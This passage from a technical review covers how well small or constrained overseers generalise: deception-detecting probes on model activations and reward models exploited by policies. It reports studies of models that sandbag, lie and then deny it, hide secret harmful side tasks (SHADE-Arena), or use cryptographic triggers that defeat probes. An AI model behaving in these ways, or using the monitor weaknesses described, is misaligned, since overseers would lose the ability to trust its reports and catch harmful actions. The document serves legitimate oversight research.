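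Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the student reaches a point early in training where it gives the right answer even for the training cases that the supervisor mislabelled. They suggest why accuracy might fall later, though they haven't proved that it must. Once the student is confident about the correctly labelled cases, those cases hardly affect training, and the mislabelled ones begin to dominate. An experiment on altered images of handwritten digits gave a similar but less clear pattern. Students trained to the end scored 1.4 points below the supervisor with 500 labels, 2.4 above it with 1,000, and 0.7 above it with 2,500. The results varied by several points between runs.

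Whether the student needs an explicit limit depends on its pretrained features as well as the number of labels. In Liu, Dong and Lei's *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), it needs none if those features vary in only a few directions. If they also vary slightly in many other directions, the student can use those directions to fit the supervisor's errors, so it needs early stopping or a penalty on its weights.

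A penalty on the student may also be redundant. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a student and a supervisor that are both linear models with a penalty on large weights. If the supervisor's penalty was already at its best value or higher, a student with the same kind of penalty can never do better than the supervisor. If the supervisor's penalty was too low, the student's own penalty can sometimes correct for it. A student with a different kind of penalty can beat even a well-tuned supervisor if that penalty suits the task better, for example because the student learned in pretraining which features matter.

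### Exceptions and mistakes

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) varied both capacity and the strength of a shortcut. It trained tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, on lists of five whole numbers. The task was to say whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was to check only the largest number. A run counted as a success if the network at any point got all 2,048 cases right on a test set where the shortcut always gave the wrong answer.

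The table gives the share of 30 runs that succeeded. The smaller network had one layer with one attention head, a component that combines information from different positions. The larger network had two layers, each with two heads.

| Training cases where the shortcut works | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

When the shortcut was useless, the smaller network learned the intended rule in a third of runs, so it could represent the rule. But when the shortcut worked 90% of the time, the network never learned the rule, even though more than 1,600 training cases contradicted the shortcut. So training may not find the intended rule even when a capacity limit leaves room for it. But the advantage of larger networks depends on the task, and it reversed on one of Chou and Hoang's other tasks, which had three possible answers.

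Chou and Hoang propose that the larger network learned the shortcut first, and that the cases that fit it then had little effect on training. The exceptions then had about 17 times as much influence as the other cases and may have pushed the network towards the real rule. Chou and Hoang found this association but haven't tested whether it is causal. Stronger weight decay made success less stable. In the setting that had worked best, 21 of 30 runs still reached a perfect score, but 15 of those later went back to something close to the shortcut.

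They take their results as a warning against balancing the data, but this doesn't follow for tasks like CelebA. At 50%, the shortcut gives no information about the answer, so the larger network failed there because it hadn't learned the sum at all, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' large networks learned their task well from balanced data.

However, when a weaker supervisor labels the student's training data, balancing only that data could reduce the student's gain. Liu and colleagues show that with enough labels a student always beats its supervisor if the rare group makes up the same share of both models' training data. If the shares differ, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels. To address this, they retrained the student on the cases it was most confident about, which improved results across ten pairs of models.

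Chou and Hoang's explanation is very similar to the one Oh and colleagues give for why accuracy falls late in training. In both, the cases the model still gets wrong come to dominate training. If those cases are real exceptions to a shortcut, further training can teach the model the intended rule, and stopping early would leave it with the shortcut. But if they are labelling mistakes, the model learns the mistakes unless training stops early.

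A limit on size involves the same choice, but a large model may also memorise the exceptions and learn nothing from them. The small networks trained on CelebA did better because they were too small to memorise the exceptions, could still learn enough of the intended rule, and were penalised heavily for errors on the rare groups. The small model trained on sentence pairs was barely penalised for its errors and learned the shortcut. Before limiting an overseer, developers could therefore have careful labellers check a sample of the training cases it gets wrong. A limit is likely to help if most of the labels in the sample are wrong. If most are right, the overseer probably needs more examples of such cases, or more capacity.

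## Experiments on probes that read a model's activations

In most of the classifier experiments, smaller networks also had less knowledge. Probes avoid this problem because researchers can change a probe's capacity without changing the model it reads.

### Tags that mean nothing

Researchers first argued about how large a probe should be when they used probes to study what language models learn about grammar. If a probe can predict each word's part of speech from a model's activations, the activations may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have memorised which part of speech goes with which word.

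To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the control task, the test that Voita and Titov later used. It assigns each word a random tag, so a probe can learn the tags only by memorising the one for each word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table gives results for probes on the language model ELMo.

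| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A rank-10 probe has to compress the activations to 10 numbers before choosing a tag. Hewitt and Liang chose this size by hand because it made memorising much harder and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. Limits reduced accuracy more on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. The most selective version of the one-hidden-layer probe scored 90.5% on this task, down from 92.3%.

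Weight decay and smaller training sets also raised selectivity at some settings. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably raise it, although it was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. Early stopping didn't work either. It helped the student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments avoid their supervisors' errors, but a random tag assigned to a common word appears often in the data, so a probe may learn it early.

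Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, whatever its size. They treat probing as an attempt to measure how much information the activations R carry about the tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before the activations are known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average prediction loss cannot fall below H(T | R), so the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate of H(T | R). Pimentel and colleagues also questioned penalising a probe for memorising, since people learn words that way too, and noted that the best solution to the control task is a lookup table.

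Pimentel and colleagues accepted that their argument implies a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the model. In principle, someone could recover the whole sentence from the activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers need a measure of how easily a probe can extract the information, but they did not supply one.

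The description length that Voita and Titov used is one such measure, since it increases with whatever a probe memorises. In one version, training also removes any units that take more bits to describe than they save, so nobody has to pick the probe's size by hand. A probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units kept 55 and 35 of them for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. The measure was also more stable than accuracy. On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was no higher for the real tags than for the random ones in eight of ten probe settings, but the real tags took fewer bits in all ten.

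This debate is about what a representation contains, but developers of a monitor care about how the probe will do on unfamiliar cases. Selectivity can mislead them, because control tasks can detect memorisation but not reliance on a shortcut. Suppose a probe has learned only to measure the length of an answer. It can't memorise random labels, and it does well on the real ones as long as length correlates with the right label, so its selectivity is high.

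### Fifteen directions out of a hundred

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested how limiting a probe affects its performance on new kinds of cases. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recognise deception in role-playing scenarios, then tested them on three other datasets, two about concealing insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

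The experiments measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. With all the activations available, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.874 on one insider-trading dataset, 0.706 on the other and 0.606 on sandbagging.

Yoo and Skapars restricted the probe to the first 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. Probes trained directly on the new datasets using only these components scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the components contained the necessary information, but the role-playing data had led the original probe to use them badly.

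They then searched for a better subset by starting with no directions and repeatedly adding whichever one most improved the AUROC on the new dataset, until the improvements became negligible. The probe's weights still came only from the role-playing data. The search selected 15, 8 and 14 directions for the three datasets, and the restricted probes performed nearly as well as probes trained on the new data.

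A probe limited to the same number of directions, chosen by how much the activations vary along them, did as well on the easiest dataset but much worse on the two harder ones. By Cover's count, a linear probe has the same capacity with any 15 directions, so the difference came entirely from which directions the probe could use.

The search used labels from the same datasets that the probe was supposed to handle without them. It needed little information from those labels, because specifying 15 directions out of 100 takes at most 58 bits. But a developer who wants to catch a kind of deception that nobody has seen yet has no labels to get that information from. Yoo and Skapars describe the result as an upper bound on what selection could achieve.

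They tried simpler ways to find the same directions. Using the directions that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than using the full set of activations. Using those that a probe trained on the new data weighted most heavily worked well on one insider-trading dataset but did worse than guessing on sandbagging. A direction can separate honest from deceptive answers in the new data and still cause a probe with the old weights to misclassify them, for example if the direction points the opposite way in the old data.

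A language model was better at choosing directions. For each direction, it read the eight role-playing examples at either extreme, described the contrast between them, and rated from 1 to 10 how well that contrast would carry over to other situations. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 directions that the model rated 6, the highest rating it gave, in both of two runs. This step used no data from the new datasets.

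| Directions available to the probe | Harder insider-trading dataset | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen using the new dataset's labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The gain is large on insider trading and small on sandbagging. These results come from one small model and one training dataset, so they are early evidence, but they suggest that limiting a probe helps when a person or another model can identify fairly well which features are superficial.

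### Why one linear probe misses some lies

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found evidence against the obvious explanation for why a linear probe fails on a new kind of deception, which is that a single direction is too simple. They studied Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model.

Their probes learned to detect whether the model had been told to pretend to be honest or to pretend to be deceptive. The model received a plain statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", once after each instruction. The probes did not read the last few words of the statement, so they couldn't rely on whether it was true.

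Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 such pairs of instructions, many aimed at a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or white lies. On ten test datasets, a probe trained with the standard pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate validation data, reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797.

Probes trained separately on each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So for almost every dataset, a linear probe could express a rule that worked, but the probe trained on the instruction pairs had learned a different one. These results don't prove that a single linear probe could cover all ten datasets, since each probe handled only its own dataset and may have used that dataset's quirks.

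Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, facts, layers and choice of token. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and none of the other three factors accounted for more than 3%.

On a dataset of answers given under pressure to lie, the standard probe scored 0.374, well below chance. In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and it truthfully answered a question about software faults in the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies correctly did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

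The 0.797 figure overstates expected performance, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing the results. For a fairer test, they generated new data for 16 known kinds of deception. The probe trained for each kind beat the standard probe in 12 cases and ranked among the top three in eight. So matching a probe to a threat often helps, but the developer has to know the threat in advance, and many of the specialised probes overlapped.

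### Larger probes and more data

The probes in both of these studies were linear, and each learned from a narrow kind of example. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) varied both the probes and the amount of data. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 conversations of 28 types. Half of the conversations end with the assistant saying something it has reason to believe is false. For instance, an assistant gives a wrong answer on purpose, then says "Yes" when the user asks whether its answer was accurate. In nearly all cases, the conversation alone determines the label, so the same data can train probes for any model. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

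They compared four probes, all reading the same six layers:

- The linear probe reads one token, scores each layer separately and averages the scores.
- The hidden-layer probe reads the same activations but puts 256 units between them and each score.
- The covariance probe combines all six layers and reads the tokens of the last exchange. It compresses each token's activations, then uses their averages and how they vary together.
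- The transformer probe is a small transformer that compares activations across the same tokens and layers.

The researchers tested the probe on SHADE-Arena, in which AI agents carry out ordinary tasks and are sometimes also given a harmful side task to do in secret. An agent asked to repay the user's friends for a holiday might also send 5,000 to someone else's account and label it "resort fees". After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "No" and "Yes".

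The four probes' AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other on most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model.

| Probe | Trained parameters on Kimi K3 | AUROC on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 43,000 | 0.89 |
| Hidden-layer | 11.0 million | 0.94 |
| Covariance | 5.5 million | 0.98 |
| Transformer | 8.1 million | 0.98 |

The two best probes had far more parameters than the linear probe, but they also read far more of the model's activations, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. The hidden-layer probe had about twice as many parameters as the covariance probe and still did worse, which suggests that reading more tokens and layers mattered more than having more parameters.

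However, the hidden-layer probe may have been at a disadvantage, because Hollinsworth and colleagues chose its training settings using another model. On Kimi K3, other settings raised its average AUROC on held-out FIBS conversations from 0.917 to 0.946. The researchers didn't train a probe with wide reach and very few parameters, which would have made the test cleaner.

The results still count against the idea that a larger probe will generalise worse. On held-out FIBS conversations with the largest Qwen3.5 model, the transformer probe scored 0.998, while the single-layer linear probes averaged 0.925. The transformer probe could clearly learn more complicated rules. If those rules had mostly captured quirks of the dataset, it should have done worse than the linear probe on SHADE-Arena, where the tasks look nothing like most of the training data. It wasn't worse by a large margin on any of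 the larger models.

With a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent steps, the linear probe, the simplest of the four, caught the most harmful steps on Nemotron-3 Ultra, while the covariance probe caught the most on Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen3.5 model. A developer who needs few false alarms would therefore have to test several probes on their particular model.

The team also trained each probe on datasets ranging from 3,000 to about 153,000 conversations. Going from 39,000 to the full set raised the average AUROC of all four probes on all three models. Most gains were below 0.03, but the hidden-layer probe on Kimi K3 gained 0.175. A flexible probe may need more data to learn a rule that generalises. But each probe saw each conversation only once, so a smaller dataset also meant less training, and the hidden-layer probe may not have finished learning from the smaller one.

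With this much data, a tighter capacity limit would also have little memorisation left to prevent. A linear probe on one layer of Kimi K3 reads 7,168 activations. By Cover's count, it could fit any labels for 3,000 conversations, but it would almost certainly fail to fit random labels for the full 153,000, so it is already too small to get a good training score by memorising.

Adding more types of conversation helped less than adding more conversations. With 39,000 conversations, doubling the number of types from 14 to 28 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. With 6,000 conversations, using several types instead of one raised the average by up to 0.049.

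*Latent Undertow* (2026) is less encouraging about generalisation. It tests probes designed to recognise the intent behind a prompt, leaving out each of 29 datasets in turn and training on the other 28. The best probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, scored 0.998 on familiar datasets and averaged 0.918 on those left out. Larger probes did better overall, but on one dataset of attacks against AI agents, the linear probe caught the most attacks and a more elaborate design caught the fewest. The paper's explanation is that the probes learned a mixture of intent and surface features of the training datasets.

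In other cases, extra capacity can't help. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers a model whose bad behaviour depends on a trigger that works like a pseudorandom function, a rule whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. A large non-linear probe could memorise every training example, but it would do no better than guessing on new inputs, because doing better would mean breaking the function's cryptographic security. A smaller probe wouldn't work either, though if it failed in training it wouldn't give false confidence. The argument covers only the worst case. According to the paper, non-linear probes may succeed where linear ones fail if the trigger is simpler.

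Researchers have moved towards larger probes. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes monitor Gemini, describe several designs more complex than a single linear layer.

### Small probes on more capable models

A developer can also keep the probe simple and change the model it reads. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They instructed each model to answer trivia questions falsely, using only questions that it answered correctly when it wasn't asked to lie.

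All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Cooney and colleagues take this as some evidence that a model's representation of its own honesty becomes easier to read as the model improves. In the FIBS experiments, too, every probe did much worse on the smallest model of each family. These results are a reason to limit the trained part of an overseer but keep the underlying model large. The comparison is imperfect, though, because larger models usually have more activations per layer, which gives even a linear probe more capacity.

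The detectors did much worse on models that had learned to lie through training. Cooney and colleagues made 13 of these from two Qwen models. One assumed that every user was a woman, chose feminine word endings in French translations, and denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The table compares lies told under instruction with lies learned in training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so random guessing gives 0.5.

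| Probe | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, reads the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Reads the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less than balanced accuracy. The probes still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four. So part of the failure came from the thresholds, which the researchers had set using ordinary conversations.

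The two probes also seem to have failed for different reasons. When the original Qwen models were instructed to behave like the gender-assuming ones, the standard probe still scored close to chance, so it had trouble with this style of lie whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it. The probe that reads the reply to "did you lie?" scored 0.85 in the same test, which suggests that training had made the lies harder for this probe to detect.

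Cooney and colleagues heavily tuned linear probes and small networks with hidden layers, each reading a single layer of the model. On GLM 5.1, one of the stronger models, the best of these detectors reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91, even on instructed lies. The researchers proposed reading several layers together as a next step.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their transformer probe on eight kinds of model, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own, each with a hidden goal or belief that it denied. The probe's AUROC was above 0.90 on five of the eight. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models with fixed assumptions about gender, and 0.63 on one trained to do badly at maths, which may not have believed that it had a hidden goal. They also used a much larger training set and a different follow-up question, so the results can't be attributed to the extra capacity alone.

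A much simpler detector, which needs no training, did equally well on these eight models. Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the 7.6-million-parameter transformer probe. The detector prompts the model to say whether it responded truthfully, then measures how much more probability the model assigns to admitting a lie than to denying it, even if the model would go on to deny lying. On SHADE-Arena, where the task was to catch harmful actions, the best trained probe on each of the three largest models caught more of them than this detector did.

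## Experiments on reward models

When a language model, called the policy, is trained against a reward model, it drifts towards whatever the reward model overrates. Experiments with policies therefore show how an overseer performs under a distribution shift that its own mistakes help to cause.

The usual formula for predicting preferences from scores, σ(r(A) − r(B)), is called the Bradley-Terry formula. To fit r, training minimises the average over all pairs of

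−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

A pair with equal scores has a loss of 0.69. If the preferred reply leads by 2, the loss is 0.13, and if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. The size of the gradient on each score is proportional to 1 − σ(lead), which is 0.5, 0.12 and 0.88 in these three cases, so pairs that the model gets wrong have the most influence. But the loss never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the lead on pairs the model already gets right.

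### Pushing a policy too far

Over-optimisation happens when the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the replies falls. Measuring it takes more human judgements than most researchers can afford, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They left out two even smaller proxies that did little better than guessing.

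The simpler of their two ways of optimising is called best-of-n. The policy writes n replies, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger n takes the chosen replies further from what the policy would normally write. The usual measure of this distance is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely a reply has become. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 replies and 10 for 60,000. Writing d for its square root, the gold score followed the curve

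R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α measures how much true reward increases at the start of optimisation, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the true reward is α²/4β, so halving β doubles the maximum true reward. In an invented example with α = 1, halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the peak from 1.25 at d = 2.5 to 2.5 at d = 5. The higher peak is hard to reach because it needs four times the KL divergence, which means going from about 1,400 replies to about 200 billion. A developer who stops at d = 2.5 still gets a true reward of 1.875, which is 50% more than before.

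Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. Reinforcement learning, the second way of optimising, followed a slightly different curve, R(d) = d(α − β log d), and the same α fitted proxies of every size. By this formula, all the proxies give the same gold score at d = 1, and the larger ones give higher scores beyond that because their β is lower. Larger proxies therefore did better because the policy could be optimised further before the proxy's errors outweighed the gains, which is the opposite of what someone hoping for a robust small overseer would want.

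The experiment was a hard test for small reward models in two respects. The labels followed the gold scores exactly, so they contained no random errors that limited capacity could have stopped a proxy from learning. The proxies had the same architecture as the gold model, so a larger proxy was more like the model it was supposed to imitate.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust, whatever combination of size and data produced that loss. If so, a small reward model could be as robust as a large one if it were trained on more comparisons, but its small size would not itself make it more robust. The extra comparisons would have to be new, because training four times on the same data did not improve the gold score, while using four times as much data improved it substantially. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward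 models of every size performed close to chance.

### Bigger judges in 2026

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran a similar experiment on creative writing with Qwen3, a family of open models. Their reward models were judges that read two stories and name the better one. The gold judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained on pairs of Reddit stories and the votes they had received. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers then used its verdicts as labels to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and used each of these judges to train a policy.

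The researchers gave the policies Elo ratings, with the gold judge deciding each match. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a rating of 1467 with a judge of the same size, 1513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1630 with a 14-billion-parameter judge, so the gains continued even when the judge was larger than the policy. On the usual Elo scale, the 163-point gap between the highest and lowest of these ratings means that the higher-rated policy would win about 72% of matches against the lower-rated one.

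Those judges gave a verdict straight away. Judges that reasoned in writing first were more accurate on the fixed test set at every size, but the policies trained with them were worse in seven of eight matched comparisons. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods.

One result does favour a limit. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250 was right on 79.2% of the test set and the version from step 300 on 82.3%, but the earlier version produced the better policy. A developer who chose a judge by its test accuracy would therefore have stopped training too late. This was a single comparison with one size of judge.

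The gold ratings are also a questionable measure of good writing. When the policy and the judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the policy began with the same line. When a larger judge from the same family compared the best stories from the two methods, those from the method without reasoning won only 42 of 80 matches. Larger judges could have an advantage partly because they imitate the gold judge's preferences more closely.

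It is still unclear whether a stronger policy needs a stronger overseer. In the 2022 experiment, a 6-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. With the reasoning judges in the newer experiment, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the last recorded step. The larger policies may have learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses sooner.

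Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the number of comparisons limits what a policy can gain. In their mathematical model, a policy with a KL budget of K and a reward model trained on M comparisons can gain at most

s√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where s is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of possible replies that suit a given prompt. The reason is that a reply which appears in no comparison is worth the average, as far as anyone can tell, so the policy gains only by choosing among replies that do appear. The best of m draws from a bell curve grows roughly as √(2 ln m).

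This limit holds however developers fit the reward model, so a larger one can't exceed it. But the analysis behind this limit assumes that each reply's reward is independent of every other's, so comparing two replies gives no information about a third. The analysis therefore leaves out generalisation, which limiting an overseer's capacity is supposed to improve.

The formula nevertheless described real reward models well. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For all three proxy sizes, the peak true reward rose almost exactly in line with √(ln M). The fit was nearly as good when about a third of the labels were wrong. Since 500 times as many comparisons raise √(ln M) by only about 40%, collecting more labels soon becomes an expensive way to make a reward model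 more robust. Developers can instead limit the policy by stopping its training sooner when comparisons are scarce.

### A narrow channel inside a full-size model

Experiments on size can't separate a loss of knowledge from a change in how the model generalises. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, kept the language model at full size and restricted what passes from it to the score. Their reward model works in three steps:

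1. A language model reads the prompt and a reply. An added layer outputs a mean m and a spread s for each of, say, 128 numbers.
2. The system draws each number at random from a bell curve with that mean and spread.
3. A small network turns the 128 numbers into a reward.

For each pair of replies, training minimises

−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) + β(C(preferred) + C(rejected)).

The first part is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. C is the cost of describing a reply, and it measures how far the chosen bell curves are from a standard one with mean 0 and spread 1. Each number adds

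½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

A number with mean 0 and spread 1 for every reply is noise and adds no penalty. One with a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.5 has a penalty of 2.3, which adds 0.23 to the loss when β = 0.1. Training therefore favours turning such a number into noise unless it reduces the loss from predicting preferences by at least 0.23. Since a coin-flip prediction has a loss of only 0.69, the model can't keep many such numbers without increasing the total loss. Miao and colleagues got their best results with 128 numbers and β = 0.1.

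The researchers first tested the method with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 1.4 billion. With a standard reward model, the gold score fell late in training while the proxy score rose. With the bottleneck, both kept rising, even when the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. With flipped labels, adding the bottleneck raised the final gold score more than enlarging the reward model did. Reward models with the bottleneck also improved as they grew from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, so the benefits of the bottleneck and of size were cumulative.

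The flipped labels were random, though, so the experiment gives no evidence about mistakes that labellers make consistently.

In a second test, a 7-billion-parameter model learned from real human preferences, and GPT-4 compared the resulting policies. On requests for help, the policy trained with the bottleneck won 54.5% of comparisons against the policy trained with a standard reward model and lost 12.0%. Its replies were also much shorter on a wide range of datasets. The bottleneck may filter out length, as Miao and colleagues conclude, but the replies could also be shorter because the policy exploits its reward model less in general.

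Miao and colleagues' extended work from 2025 gives more direct evidence about generalisation. They trained reward models from four language models, with and without the bottleneck, and measured how often each picked the better of two answers. The table averages their results over two test sets that resemble the training data and four that don't.

| Language model | Familiar data, standard | Familiar data, bottleneck | Unfamiliar data, standard | Unfamiliar data, bottleneck |
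|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 72.9% | 73.2% | 56.3% | 59.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 71.8% | 73.2% | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7% | 73.5% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.2% | 73.8% | 64.1% | 65.4% |

The bottleneck made little difference on familiar data but helped on unfamiliar data in all 16 comparisons, by a modest average of about 2 points. We would expect this pattern if limiting capacity improves generalisation without reducing competence. The gain was largest for the model that generalised worst without the bottleneck and smallest for the one that generalised best, so newer models may benefit less.

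These experiments limit the information that reaches the score, not the size of the language model. The model in front of the bottleneck has 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is plenty to memorise training pairs, and it could pass a remembered verdict through the bottleneck using very little of the available capacity. The method also saves a developer no computing costs. The results support narrowing what reaches the score, but they are not evidence that a smaller language model would bring the same gain.

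### Outliers as a warning sign

The bottleneck could also help detect when a policy was exploiting its reward model. Miao and colleagues found that such a policy's bad replies lay far from ordinary ones in the space of the compressed numbers. They had GPT-4 identify the bad replies by checking for excessive caution, repetition and failure to address the request.

Their later method turns this into a statistical test. It measures how far a reply is from the replies the policy gave before reinforcement learning, using the Mahalanobis distance, which scales distance by the normal spread in each direction. If the original replies follow a bell curve in 128 dimensions, their squared distances average 128, and only about 1% exceed 168. The method flags replies beyond this 1% cut-off and reports the share flagged. During training with a standard reward model, this share stayed low at first, then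 rose sharply as the exploitation began.

Developers could use such a jump as a signal to stop, without a gold reward model or new labels. The test depends on the bottleneck, because in the internal space of a standard reward model, replies were more scattered and outliers were often harmless.

The distance measures change, not whether the change is bad. A policy that learned something new and useful could also produce outliers, and a policy that exploited the reward model with ordinary-looking replies might not produce any.

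Miao and colleagues also subtracted from the reward a multiple of the distance, to discourage the policy from producing outliers. This helped most on prompts about harmful topics, where the bottleneck alone hadn't fully prevented exploitation. On those prompts, Qwen2.5 trained with the bottleneck alone won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8% against a version trained with a standard reward model and a penalty on KL divergence. With the distance penalty added, it won 33.9% and lost 27.1%.

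Once training penalises the distance, however, a low share of outliers is no longer independent evidence that the policy is behaving well.

### What reward models store

Bottlenecks and smaller models are supposed to stop a reward model from storing exceptions, so it matters which exceptions it stores. Verhoeven and colleagues calculated their memorisation scores for two sets of human preferences, PRISM with about 58,000 pairs and COMMUNITY with about 137,000. They trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 subsets of each set, leaving every pair out of five subsets. They included or left out all of a person's pairs together, so that a model trained without one pair couldn't learn that person's tastes from the others.

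They found three patterns:

- The models memorised easy pairs, in which people strongly preferred one reply, more than hard and contested ones.
- They memorised accidents of how the data came about. In PRISM, which has replies from 21 language models, they learned to favour the style of particular models. In COMMUNITY, they learned something about a group of people who had mostly joined in a second wave of recruitment.
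- They applied simple rules too widely to new pairs, favouring replies that were long or did what the user asked. They got exceptions right mainly when they had seen them in training, such as a preferred reply of a single word or a justified refusal.

The Bradley-Terry loss may explain the first pattern, since it favours a wider score gap between the two responses even when the model already ranks them correctly. On PRISM, training also favoured a wider gap when people's preference was stronger, which would exaggerate the effect. But the pattern also appeared on COMMUNITY, where the strength of a preference was only implicit in other people's ratings.

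The researchers tested whether size mattered by repeating a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model of 3 billion parameters. It memorised slightly more than the smaller model and did hardly any better on unseen pairs, and the same features predicted what it memorised. Both models had far more capacity than they needed. Training adjusted only about 2% of the smaller model's parameters, but that was still 22.5 million, or at least 200 for every training pair. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when capacity is low enough to constrain what a model learns.

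The analysis by Verhoeven and colleagues suggests that limiting a reward model's capacity could leave the length shortcut in place, as in the earlier example of 1,000 pairs. A model without room to memorise the exceptions would be less accurate on its training data but just as biased towards length when judging new replies. They didn't test this, and their analysis finds associations, not causes. But this prediction fits the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, in which small networks learned the intended rule only when training gave the exceptions extra weight.

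Shorter training had a small benefit. The reward models were most accurate on unseen pairs after one pass through the data, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on COMMUNITY. After three passes, which the researchers used to study memorisation, accuracy fell to 63% and 69%.

### Scoring meaning or scoring words

A reward model's shape can matter as much as its capacity. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds that learn from the same data, with the same loss and the same language model. An explicit reward model reads off the language model's internal summary h of the prompt and reply, and scores it with one learned weight per number:

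r = u · h.

An implicit reward model has no such layer. Its score is

r = β ln(π(reply)/π₀(reply)),

where π is the probability that the language model in training gives to the reply and π₀ is the probability before training. Developers use this kind whenever they train a policy directly on preferences, a method called direct preference optimisation, or DPO.

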